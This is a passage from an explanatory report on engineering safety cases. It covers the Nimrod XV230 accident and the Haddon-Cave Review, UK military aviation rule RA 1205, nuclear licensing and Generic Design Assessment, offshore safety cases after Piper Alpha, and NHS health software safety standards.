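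Fenn and colleagues accept that design arguments are too complicated for many operators, but object that a bow-tie does not show how each barrier reduces risk. Without that information, operators have less flexibility when circumstances change, and their safety work becomes a matter of checking conformance. For instance, if an airline wanted to drop the rehearsals, a bow-tie would show that training and the independent check remain, but not whether they are enough.

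This is a good objection to bow-ties, but the chute example does not fully answer it either. It shows that rehearsals support the claim that crews follow the procedure correctly, without estimating how much they contribute. The airline would know which claim it was weakening but not how much risk it was adding. To answer the objection, the operational case would need numbers like those for the storage tank, or at least a minimum standard for each check.

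The two approaches are compatible. Acfield and Weaver themselves put a bow-tie at the centre of an argument about managing change, and *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry* (Stanley, 2026) brings bow-ties into the management of offshore safety cases. If each barrier in a bow-tie referred to an operational claim point, night-shift staff would have a picture they can use, and engineers could trace the barriers back to the design argument.

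### What remains untested

Fenn and colleagues acknowledge that one design may have several operators and therefore several operational safety cases. Their collider paper considers this only in an imagined scenario, where one operator relies on the waiting time, another on the measured temperature and a third on both. The third needs a rule for when the time has passed but the block is still hot, or the block is cool but the time has not passed. Waiting until both conditions hold may be safer, but operators would need training in the rule. Fenn and colleagues do not work out how a developer would keep track of all three arrangements.

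Operational mitigations can also fail together. Suppose a crew member forgets to switch a door to manual on one flight in 1,000, and the colleague who checks misses one such mistake in 100. If the failures are independent, the door opens with the chute armed once in 100,000 flights. But if crews forget mainly when a late arrival has them rushing, and the same rush makes the checker miss half of the mistakes, this happens once in 2,000 flights, fifty times as often. The operational argument is the same in both cases, because it lists the training and the check as separate supports. Fenn and colleagues say that engineers need a process for finding such common causes, but do not provide one.

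They also planned to evaluate the method with designers and operators, but neither of their papers reports such an evaluation. Hawkins likewise leaves it to future work to apply his method to more complex systems and have independent developers assess it.

Safety cases in general have the same problem. Habli and colleagues conclude that the empirical evidence for their value is weak. They report that the main study of whether safety cases work, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), relied on existing literature and on what interviewees said about their own practice. They also say that published accounts of large projects using safety cases are little more than detailed anecdotes. This criticism comes from inside the field, since Hawkins, a co-author, later helped develop operational claim points.

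They do not conclude that safety cases fail, because any safety activity is hard to evaluate when accidents are rare, systems differ and companies seldom share their safety cases. But a safety case costs money that an organisation could spend on something else, such as complying with detailed rules for its industry. Researchers therefore need to find out whether, and when, safety cases do better than the alternatives.

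Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare structured safety cases for aircraft software with detailed hazard logs and with the documents produced under DO-178C, an aviation software standard. Researchers would assess whether engineers understood and controlled the software's contribution to hazards, then look for a reduction in software-related safety events over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar wheel-braking system but reduce accidents and incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. They concede that the study would be expensive and consider observing real projects more practical.

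They also hold that a case study invented to illustrate a method can explain the method but has no external validity. The pump and chute examples are of this kind. The collider example starts from a safety case that other people wrote and CERN validated, but Fenn and colleagues could not see CERN's maintenance procedures, so they had to guess at the operating side.

Fenn and colleagues theorize that operators will better understand the safety impact of their work if they can see how it connects to the design argument. An airline could test this by giving some maintenance crews the usual servicing schedule and others the same schedule with the relevant hazard and safety claim beside each task. If the theory is right, when time is short the crews with the fuller schedule should be less likely to postpone the tasks that matter most to safety.

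## The Nimrod loss and the rule of a single owner

A safety case can tell crews which tasks matter most only if somebody has checked it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, listed the danger of fire from a hot air duct near the fuel system. The company that wrote the case did not assess that hazard properly, a Ministry of Defence team graded it tolerable, and an independent adviser approved the company's work without reading it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

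### How fuel met a hot duct

Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so a military Board of Inquiry relied largely on photographs and recovered recording equipment. It concluded that fuel had probably escaped into the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near the joint between wing and fuselage, and ignited on a hot duct. According to a Ministry of Defence statement carried by Wired-Gov (2007), the fuel probably reached the duct through a gap between two types of insulation.

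The Defence Secretary then appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to look into the wider causes, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames design flaws that the manufacturers introduced in three stages:

- In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct. According to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, the duct carried hot air between engines so that crews could shut them down and restart them in flight.
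- In about 1979 British Aerospace added a supplementary cooling pack, which had a hot duct of its own.
- In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted a permanent system for refuelling in the air.

Haddon-Cave is certain that the ducts ignited the fuel but less sure where the fuel came from. He thinks the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, based on evidence that emerged after the Board reported, and the next most likely was a leaking fuel coupling. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he says the pipes were at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic fire suppression.

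The designers of the refuelling system could find the danger only by asking where overflowing fuel would go and what it would touch. The answer depended on work that other engineers had done ten and twenty years earlier.

Later warnings included fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s, which people came to treat as normal. Haddon-Cave says the rupture of a cooling-pack duct on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". But the ministry was not monitoring trends in fuel leaks and had not analysed past duct failures, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review.

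### How Hazard H73 got through

Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. By then the Nimrod had been in service for more than thirty years, so its engineers were writing a case for design decisions their predecessors had made.

BAE Systems, the successor to Hawker Siddeley and British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

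The case listed the fire danger from the ducts as Hazard H73. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work.

BAE Systems presented the work at handover meetings in 2004. According to the Review, it gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team had given the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and did not read the reports carefully. The person QinetiQ sent to the critical meeting had not been properly briefed, and QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

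The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave's Review shows that ministry staff had the last chance to deal with H73 and got it wrong, although he says in his speech that the ministry outsourced the case entirely. Writing the case in-house would therefore not have been enough to save the aircraft.

Each organisation had a reason to think that another had done the checking. The project team had a manufacturer that knew the aircraft, and QinetiQ to watch the manufacturer. The manufacturer had told QinetiQ that the work was complete, and the customer seemed satisfied. Checks that can fail together give much less protection than the same number of independent checks, as with the hurried crew member and checker at the airliner's door.

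The people most likely to question the grading never saw it. Haddon-Cave reports that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped draw up the case and very few people there knew it existed. He agrees with the RAF commander who said air and ground crews had to take part in any review, because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

### What thirty years of flying proved

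Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the Review draws a parallel with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, where "success-engendered optimism" was also among the causes.

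A good service record is weak evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a fleet has flown for thirty years without a particular kind of fire. If such fires happen once every ten years on average, the chance of thirty years without one is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The record is good evidence against a rate higher than one fire a decade. But it is no reason to dismiss a rate of one every thirty years, because at that rate a fleet would have a clean record 37 per cent of the time.

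The Nimrod's record was weaker than this, because the aircraft and its work had changed. British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989, about twelve years before work on the safety case began in 2001. On the same reasoning, twelve years without a fire would rule out only rates higher than one fire every four years. The RAF also used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the aircraft were getting older and harder to maintain. Flights in the 1970s were therefore evidence about a younger aircraft operated under different conditions.

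Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases in general set out to show that equipment was safe when they should have looked for ways it might not be. Cases for old aircraft often described the aircraft as originally designed and ignored their age. He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". He also warned that diagrams in Goal Structured Notation can encourage the same mistake, since the top goal already asserts that the system is safe. One answer is to add defeaters, which record reasons for doubt, to the diagrams, as Bloomfield and colleagues do.

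He also endorses advice on old systems from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York. They think it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case the developer should have written at the time. They would instead start from current operations, list the hazards and their controls, and identify the controls that are inadequate. On the Nimrod, that approach would have directed attention to a bay with fuel, hot ducts and no fire suppression.

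### Pressure on the project team

The Review also blames the way the ministry ran its support for aircraft. A defence review in 1998 began years of cuts and reorganisation, and the logistics organisation had a target of cutting its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. In the same year, a team inspecting the Nimrod fleet's airworthiness warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Notes of a ministry meeting dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

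The leader of the Nimrod project team had to save money, reorganise and support two wars. He also had to keep the aircraft flying past its planned retirement because its replacement was late. He told the Review that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of airworthiness oversight above him. Haddon-Cave thinks XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006 if the replacement had been on time.

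This resembles the drift under cost pressure that Rasmussen described, and the evidence for it is better here than at Bhopal because the Review had testimony from people who made the decisions. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* says the pressures "go some way to explaining" the failures of the team's leaders but do not excuse them. Reading the reports would have cost very little compared with the savings the team had to find.

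### The replies to the Review

The Review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers. Hugh Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it sat in Ministry of Defence premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but he thinks its conclusions leave no doubt about its independence. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: three from BAE Systems, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ and two former chiefs of defence logistics.

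BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepts full responsibility for "a number of failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures" and apologises unreservedly. This admission concerns procedures, but Haddon-Cave's most serious charge against the company is that it deliberately withheld the number of open hazards from its customer. The apology therefore does not show that the company agreed with everything he found.

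The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the mistakes and said that Haddon-Cave had identified areas "where we have failed in our duty", according to Wired-Gov.

The project team's leader gave his account at the inquest, before the Review appeared. Army Technology reports that he called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe. He also said that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion there as "improbable". He thought the grade should have been higher, and said that a higher grade would have led to further action. He and Haddon-Cave agreed that the grading was wrong, though the leader put more of the blame on the design.

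The coroner and Haddon-Cave disagreed more sharply. The coroner recommended grounding the whole fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs, and accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave replied that the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of the ALARP test. He also rejected the accusation, because he attributed the failures to structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

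Haddon-Cave's central conclusion is that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, though nobody can test it. H73 was already on the engineers' list. They needed to assess it properly, and the ministry then needed to pay for a remedy or restrict the aircraft's flying.

### One owner at a time

Haddon-Cave recommended a single, concise Risk Case for each aircraft type, owned by the regulator and written by the regulator or the armed services. The Military Aviation Authority's regulation, RA 1205, keeps the name "safety case" but assigns the case first to the senior responsible owner, who runs the acquisition programme, and then to the operating duty holder, who is responsible for operating the aircraft. If a civilian company flies the aircraft, its accountable manager takes the duty holder's place. The Authority only reviews the case, which is better because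 a regulator that owned the case would be checking its own argument.

The eighth issue of RA 1205, from 2022, appears to be current. The change log for the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory article (RA) 1000 series* (2014) shows no later revision up to 28 November 2025. A 2026 *Notice of Authorized Amendment* from the Authority revises several related rules but not RA 1205, though a separate notice that year could have revised it.

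| Stage | Owner of the case | What the rule and its guidance expect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to entry into service | Senior responsible owner | The future operator endorses the case at the outline and full business cases, and the Authority scrutinises it |
| Transfer | Passes to the operating duty holder | Independent assurance, a formal review, a review of the safety statement and notice to the Authority |
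| In service | Operating duty holder | A review and a safety statement at least every 12 months |
| Development flying, at any stage | Duty holder for that flying | A separate case before anyone accepts the risk |

The senior responsible owner holds the case from the concept stage because safety is easiest to change before anyone has chosen a design. The project team has to show that operating risks have influenced the choice of aircraft, or say what else will control them, such as extra training. The future operator also has to endorse decisions that could affect the later safety argument. For example, an operator who expects to fly at night over the sea can object to a design that is safe only by day while there is still time to change it.

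Before in-service flying puts anyone's life at risk, the duty holder must take ownership of the aircraft's safety case from the people who bought the aircraft. A formal review checks whether the argument and evidence remain valid for the way the operator will use the aircraft. It covers training, personnel, infrastructure and logistics as well as equipment, so an aircraft with a sound design but no trained mechanics should fail.

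The duty holder then makes a safety statement, personally declaring that every risk to life from the aircraft is both ALARP and tolerable within a defined context. The statement should also list any concerns about the case and any risks the duty holder has passed to a more senior officer. He presents it to the senior duty holder above him, so that the senior duty holder cannot later claim to have been unaware of the concerns.

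The duty holder who owns a safety case cannot produce all the evidence for it alone. Manufacturers, equipment teams and airfield services supply much of it, and some of these organisations are outside the duty holder's control. The duty holder must make sure that their heads understand what the safety case needs from them. They should then tell the duty holder about any deviation or deficiency that could affect the case.

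RA 1205 makes single ownership, the timing of the transfer and the safety statement binding. The formal review at transfer and the duty to report deficiencies are weaker requirements, because they appear under "acceptable means of compliance", the Authority's standard way of meeting the binding rules.

### Why one aircraft type can have several cases

The single-owner rule applies to each safety case, not to each type of aircraft. Development flying, in which crews test a new or modified aircraft, needs its own case because it is safe for different reasons.

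The in-service case might have to support flights anywhere in the world, in poor weather, by any qualified front-line crew regardless of experience. It therefore relies heavily on a complete safety assessment of the equipment. That assessment is unfinished during development, because the test flights are partly meant to gather evidence for it. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that the development case can instead rely on skilled trials staff, a tightly controlled environment and specific approval of each trial.

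Neither argument can replace the other. A hundred clean flights by test pilots in good weather are poor evidence about a new pilot in a storm, and nobody could test a new aircraft if its first flight had to wait for a finished in-service case. The two cases can exist at the same time under different owners. The duty holder for the development flying should find out what evidence the in-service case will need, so that the trials provide it.

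The same reasoning applies when two organisations fly the same type of aircraft in different ways. Suppose an RAF squadron uses it for low-level night patrols, while a contractor uses it to tow targets in daylight. Tests of the wing's strength support both safety cases. The squadron's training in night vision equipment supports only the squadron's case, and the contractor needs an argument about the tow cable that the squadron does not. If they shared one case, its owner would have to vouch for the daily practice of an organisation he did not run.

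Separate cases create a new problem, because each may depend on the other. The Authority gives the example of a contractor that maintains an aircraft and flies it to test the work. The contractor's case can reuse much of the operator's evidence about the aircraft, and the operator's case relies on the contractor's maintenance. The Authority wants each case to list exactly what it takes from the other, and the two organisations to have a reliable way to report weaknesses. Safety case contracts, which record what one module of an argument needs from another, would suit this well.

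### Whether the rules would have saved XV230

The project team commissioned the Nimrod's safety case, signed off the company's work and graded the remaining hazards. The team already came closest to being the case's single owner, so requiring only that there be one owner might have changed nothing. The important change in RA 1205 is that the operator must own the in-service case.

That rule directly addresses the ignorance at Kinloss. Under RA 1205, an operating duty holder would have owned the case and chaired an annual review of it with specialists in equipment, training and logistics. People who dealt with fuel leaks could have reported them to someone with the power to act.

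The rules would also have given engineers a chance to find the danger in 1989. When an aircraft returns to development for a major modification, the senior responsible owner has to manage the changes to the safety argument. Somebody would have had to explain why the refuelling system was safe beside the ducts, though it would still have depended on that person's ability whether they thought of an overflow.

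The open hazards should have been easy to catch. A duty holder cannot honestly declare every risk to life tolerable when nobody has classified nearly a third of the hazards. An independent assessor and the Authority would also have examined the case before the aircraft entered service. But the Authority reviews a safety case report, which only summarises the evidence. BAE Systems' presentation was also misleading, and this went unnoticed because nobody checked it against the full reports. A reviewer today would catch the same omission by asking for the hazard log and counting the open entries.

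The wrong grade for H73 would have been harder to catch, because the log looked complete once the project team had graded the hazard "Tolerable". A duty holder who is an experienced pilot may know that the aircraft leaks but not how likely the fuel is to ignite, and has to rely on engineers for that, as the project team relied on BAE Systems. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5012* (2022) offers some protection, because it requires a separate, independently evaluated safety assessment of the aircraft's design to support the operator's case.

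However, formal independence was not enough in 2004, when QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Under RA 1205, assessors should have suitable qualifications and experience and be free of commercial pressure and pressure from colleagues or superiors, but such a rule cannot make them read the reports. A duty holder could do more by asking the assessor to explain the three worst hazards from memory.

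The checks also become less independent after entry into service. Since 2022, the duty holder has carried out the annual assurance of his own safety case (Military Aviation Authority, 2022). Under RA 1205, he should "strongly consider" further independent assurance if the operating context changes, but he decides whether to seek it. An owner who believes his aircraft is "safe anyway" is unlikely to do so.

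The Authority's guidance says that a system is unsafe until someone proves it safe, which reverses the assumption made about the Nimrod. The personal statement gives the duty holder a strong reason to take this seriously, because his name is on it and his own crews fly the aircraft. But many people signed the Nimrod safety case too, and people can sign an annual form out of habit. Financial pressure also remains. The duty holder can record his concerns and refer a risk upwards, but he may not control the money needed to fix it.

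A reporting duty will not make a supplier disclose a deficiency it is deliberately concealing, as BAE Systems' silence shows. The duty works better against honest misunderstanding, for example when a supplier does not realise that a late inspection undermines someone else's safety claim.

A decade after the accident, the Authority was still finding some of the old faults. Its *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (Military Aviation Authority, 2019) says that equipment teams often still led the management of safety cases and concentrated on the equipment. The Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* adds that many cases had become stores of evidence with no coherent argument. These findings prompted the 2019 version of RA 1205, so they are evidence against the earlier rules but don't show how well the current ones work.

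A change of duty holder is a particularly weak point. RA 1205 calls for a review when a new duty holder takes over, but the review may follow "as soon as reasonably practicable" if it cannot happen beforehand. Until then, the new duty holder owns a safety case he may not have examined, while his crews are flying the aircraft.

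## Nuclear plants and offshore platforms, where the operator answers for the design

In Britain, a company must hold a nuclear site licence before it installs or operates a reactor. The licensee is legally responsible for the power station's whole safety case, including the parts about a reactor that another company designed. It keeps that responsibility for the decades the station runs, even as its managers change. In military aviation, by contrast, the buyer hands an aircraft's safety case to the operator.

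In *Safety Cases* (2026), a guide for its inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains what this ownership involves. The licensee may buy analysis from contractors, but it must set the scope of their work, understand the assumptions and be able to act on the results. The people who will use the case must help prepare it. A manager may have the title "safety case owner", but the company keeps the legal duty. Responsibility can still move within the company, for example from the design project team to the station's managers, and ONR expects a formal handover that the new managers accept.

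### From early design to a cleared site

ONR's guides describe a typical sequence of stages, in which the licensee completes each safety case before the risk changes, but ONR does not impose a fixed set.

| Stage | Typical name of the case | What the case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | Preliminary safety report | What the main hazards are, and why the company could build and run such a plant safely |
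| Before construction | Pre-construction safety report | The detailed design meets the safety objectives, and any remaining confirmatory work is listed |
| Before operation | Pre-commissioning and pre-operational safety reports | The plant as built meets the safety criteria, and staff can test it safely |
| Operation | Station safety case | Operating procedures keep the plant within its limits, and risks are ALARP |
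| After operation | Post-operational safety case | Equipment that safety still depends on stays in adequate condition until decommissioning starts |
| Decommissioning | Decommissioning safety case | The dismantling work is safe, and the hazard falls steadily |
| After decommissioning | Post-decommissioning safety case | The remaining risks are low enough for the site to leave the licensing system |

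Under ONR's principle SC.3, each case in the sequence "takes into account the implications from previous stages and for future stages". Suppose the operating case will depend on inspecting a certain weld every ten years. If the designers have put the weld where no inspection tool can reach, they can easily move it while it is still on a drawing. Once builders have poured concrete around it, the operator may have no way to collect the evidence the case needs. The early case therefore has to record the future inspection, and the pre-construction case has to show that the layout allows it.

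ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes the stages more fully. The design is normally frozen before construction, and later changes go through formal control. Staff then commission the plant, often first without nuclear material, when the only risks are those of any industrial site, and then with it. By the end, the tests should have demonstrated every aspect of nuclear safety. Procedures may be stricter during commissioning than in normal operation, because nobody has yet confirmed that everything works.

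The 2026 guide replaced this one and a separate guide on periodic reviews. ONR says the new guide removed repetition without fundamentally changing the standards. The change followed a government-commissioned review that called for a "fundamental reset" of how the industry develops safety cases. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is for companies to use their cases to run the plant, rather than produce them mainly to satisfy the regulator. ONR also asks companies, in the new guide, to disclose where they used artificial intelligence to draft or analyse a case, and to check the results. ONR is revising the principles underlying the guide, including SC.3, and the final version is expected in December 2026, according to NIA's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

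### Getting the case onto the plant

The licensee has to extract from the safety case everything people must do, which ONR calls the implementable requirements. These include inspections, maintenance, operating instructions, training, emergency plans and limits on how staff run the plant.

Suppose a reactor has a backup cooling pump that should start automatically. If it does not, the case claims that an operator will start it by hand within 30 minutes. These claims might produce five requirements:

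- an operating rule that staff shut the reactor down if the pump is out of service for more than three days
- a monthly test of the automatic start
- a written instruction for starting the pump by hand
- regular practice of that instruction
- a minimum number of people on each shift, so that someone is free to go to the pump

Under the 2022 guide, inspectors sought assurance that the licensee had recorded every requirement in a form that lets people trace it to the plant. For the pump, an inspector could pick the monthly test from the safety case, find it in the maintenance schedule and ask for last month's result. According to ONR, a common symptom of a poor case is that its requirements are scattered through the text. If the pump test appears only in a chapter on electrical faults, the maintenance planner may never learn of it.

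Claims about people are harder to track. To test such a claim about the pump, the licensee could time an ordinary night shift starting it by hand, with alarms sounding and two colleagues off sick. ONR also warns of safety cases that rely on operators to act correctly and in time without properly supporting that claim.

Licensees usually keep a fault schedule, a table that lists each fault with its frequency, its consequences and the equipment and human actions that protect against it. It serves some of the same purpose as the operational claim points that Fenn and colleagues proposed. An engineer who wants to cut the night shift can look up which faults need a person to respond.

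The licensee must also review the whole case periodically, and ONR does not expect the interval to exceed ten years without a robust justification. In each review, the licensee compares the plant with current standards, examines its actual condition and looks ahead at least another ten years.

### Assessing a reactor before anyone will operate it

A vendor may want to know whether Britain would accept its reactor before any company has agreed to buy one. ONR and the Environment Agency offer a voluntary process for this, called Generic Design Assessment (GDA). They began assessing the first four designs in 2007. The vendors withdrew two, and the regulators finished assessing the other two in 2012 and 2017.

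ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the assessment into three steps. In the first, which takes about 12 months, ONR and the vendor agree the scope and identify gaps in the documents. In the second, which also takes about 12 months, ONR looks for "showstoppers", problems that could rule the design out. In the third, which takes about 24 months, ONR's specialists examine samples of the detailed case.

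A vendor that succeeds receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, valid for ten years. It means ONR is confident that a company could build and run the reactor safely on a site within the "generic site envelope", the range of earthquakes, weather, nearby population and other conditions that the vendor assumed. The confirmation is not legally binding. ONR explains that a company can obtain a site licence without one, and that having one does not guarantee a licence.

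The future licensee still has much to add. Suppose the vendor assumed a peak ground acceleration of no more than 0.25 g, but a survey of the chosen site finds that it could reach 0.3 g. The licensee would have to show that the reactor can withstand the stronger shaking, strengthen it or build elsewhere. It must also develop a site-specific safety case before construction, choose suppliers, complete the detailed design and gather evidence from manufacture and testing.

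ONR records the more significant gaps as Assessment Findings, which the licensee must resolve later. A gap qualifies if, for example, closing it depends on the site, on how the licensee organises its staff, or on tests that can be run only once the plant exists. For the UK HPR1000, a reactor that completed GDA in 2022, *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design AR01* contains one such finding on the environmental side. The finding requires the future site operator, which did not yet exist, to set up arrangements for managing the commitments, findings, requirements and assumptions that it will inherit.

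The vendor must therefore record every assumption and commitment in its case, including those on operating rules and maintenance, and show how it could pass them on. ONR encourages future licensees and experienced plant operators to take part in GDA, but cannot insist on it because the vendor may not have a customer. When a licensee comes forward, ONR assesses how well it understands the case and whether it takes responsibility for it. The licensee needs to know the plant's hazards and how to control them, and be an "intelligent customer", able to judge the work it buys.

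In ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, the regulators now aim to finish the second and third steps within two years, down from the three that the 2024 guidance suggests. They plan to do so by requiring a stable design and a full set of documents at the start. They also report that some companies are applying for a site licence without any GDA. Those companies must still provide information equivalent to the third step before ONR allows safety-related construction. Skipping GDA may help with ownership, because the company that will answer for the reactor is present when ONR questions the design.

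### What the Piper Alpha inquiry found

In offshore oil and gas, operators became responsible for the safety case after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990.

He concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its relief valve and fitted a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The permit system, which should have warned the night shift, had broken down, and so had the handover between shifts.

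The platform's defences failed for different reasons. Its firewater pumps could start automatically, but staff had switched them to manual because divers were in the water and might have been pulled into the intakes. The firewalls could resist a fire but not an explosion. Correcting one of these faults would not have corrected the other. Occidental already controlled both the equipment and how its people used it, but that had not been enough. The law had not required the company to examine them together and show that the result was safe.

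Cullen made 106 recommendations. He wanted each installation's operator to submit a safety case to the regulator. The case would show that the operator had identified and controlled the major hazards, had an adequate system for managing safety, and had provided a temporary refuge where people could survive until they escaped. He also recommended moving offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive. He saw the case mainly as a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and ONR wants to restore that purpose in nuclear power.

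### What the offshore regulations require

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* now cover the seas around Great Britain. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* explains that the older rules still apply in estuaries and other internal waters. The duty holder for a production platform is its operator, while the duty holder for any other installation, such as a mobile drilling rig, is its owner, meaning whoever controls its operation. The company licensed to extract the oil must also ensure that any operator it appoints is capable of the job.

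**Design notification.** The operator of a new production platform must describe the design to the regulator before submitting its field development plan, and early enough to change the design and the safety case in response to any comments the regulator makes within three months. Offshore law therefore requires the future operator to be involved while the design can still change, whereas GDA can only encourage this.

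Before the design is complete, the operator must also set up a verification scheme, which continues for as long as the platform exists. An independent verifier examines the equipment that could cause a major accident if it failed, or that is meant to prevent or limit one. The verifier cannot examine anything it has been responsible for.

The operator must send the safety case to the regulator at least six months before production starts, and cannot start until the regulator accepts it. For a drilling rig, the owner must send the case at least three months before moving the rig to work in British waters. The case must show that the operator or owner, known as the duty holder, has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and chosen suitable controls. It must also show that the duty holder can manage its contractors. The duty holder must include a statement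 that the list of critical equipment and the plan for maintaining it are suitable, and may make this statement only after considering the verifier's reservations.

The duty holder refers any material change in the safety case to the verifier. A revision that materially changes an accepted case also needs the regulator's acceptance before it takes effect.

The duty holder must review the safety case thoroughly at least every five years, twice as often as ONR normally expects of a nuclear plant.

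When a platform changes hands, the regulations treat everything the old duty holder did to comply as if the new one had done it. The platform therefore always has a responsible owner, and production need not stop while the buyer writes a new case. But on the first day the buyer may be responsible for a safety argument that none of its engineers has read, as a new duty holder in military aviation may be.

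### Owning engineering that someone else did

The main benefit of making the operator answer for the design is that the designer and the operator cannot each leave a hazard to the other. If a reactor's backup pump depends on a monthly test, the operator cannot claim that either the pump's design or its testing was the vendor's concern. The operator therefore has a strong reason to ask about both before buying the reactor.

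The drawback is that the licensee may not be able to judge the answers. A vendor's engineers may have worked on a reactor for decades before the licensee hired its first employee. The licensee could pay the vendor to write the case and then sign it, but that would be hard to defend after the Nimrod accident. ONR's guide reproduces Haddon-Cave's criticism of owners who routinely hand their cases to consultants with little practical knowledge of the equipment.

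Independent checks help, but they cannot replace the owner's understanding. An offshore verifier reports to the duty holder and examines critical equipment, not the whole safety argument. ONR examines only samples of a design, and does not normally reassess at a site what it has already assessed in GDA. A Design Acceptance Confirmation does not show that the company buying a reactor understands it, though it is good evidence about the reactor itself.

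ONR could test that understanding by giving the licensee's own engineers a problem the vendor has not already solved. It might ask which safety claims would weaken if a backup pump were out of service for a week during a heatwave, and what the station should do. A company that had to ask the vendor for every answer would not be ready to take responsibility for the safety case, however good the vendor's documents were.

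Making the operator responsible for the design suits an experienced company with its own engineers better than a new one buying an unfamiliar reactor. The new company still has to acquire the knowledge eventually, because the vendor may stop supporting the design while the power station is still running. ONR expects the periodic review to check whether the manufacturer will continue to support the equipment and whether spare parts will be available. If not, the licensee has to decide for itself whether a substitute part preserves the original safety claim.

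## Health software in England, where maker and user each write a case

In England, the company that makes health software writes one safety case, and each hospital or surgery that uses it writes another. No single organisation is responsible for both, whereas a nuclear licensee is responsible for the safety of a reactor even when another company designed it.

Two NHS standards, introduced in 2009 and last updated in 2018, require separate safety cases from the manufacturer (DCB0129) and from the organisation that deploys the software (DCB0160). *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), written for NHS England, explains which medical software the standards cover. They apply to a drug interaction checker inside a prescribing system, but not to the software embedded in an insulin pump or to a standalone software medical device that is not part of a health IT system.

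The standards deal only with harm to patients, whereas ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, also covers harm to users. More usefully, DCB0129 requires a company to give the hospital its clinical safety case report, whereas ISO 14971 lets it keep its risk file private and tell customers only about the remaining risks. The report sets out the hazards, the controls built into the software and the controls the company expects the hospital to carry out. Shahidipour calls these last ones "transferred risk control measures".

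A developer can write one safety case for all its customers, but each customer has to write its own, even if another customer has already assessed the same product. NHS England tells family doctors to understand the manufacturer's assessment and then form their own. The regional board that plans local services may help with this assessment, but the practice remains responsible. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the NHS nationally assessed some systems for sorting patients' requests, but each practice still had to work out how to run them safely.

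### A wrong dose, from the developer's log to the ward

Suppose a company sells a prescribing system that calculates children's doses from their weight. Doctors give a certain drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram. A child weighs 12 kilograms, or about 26 pounds, so the right dose is 180 milligrams. A nurse reads the weight off a scale set to pounds and types in 26. The system shows 390 milligrams, more than twice the right dose.

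The developer's staff should find this hazard by asking what could go wrong with each function of the software. They record it in a hazard log, along with the possible harm, the controls and a final assessment of the risk. The hospital also keeps a hazard log.

| | Developer's log, under DCB0129 | Hospital's log, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The system shows an overdose because someone entered the wrong weight | The same, with local causes: three scales that can switch to pounds, and old weights copied across from the clinic's records |
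| Controls | "kg" beside the box, a warning if the weight is unlikely for the child's age, the weight displayed next to the dose | Scales that show only kilograms, a fresh weight for every child on admission, a pharmacist's check |
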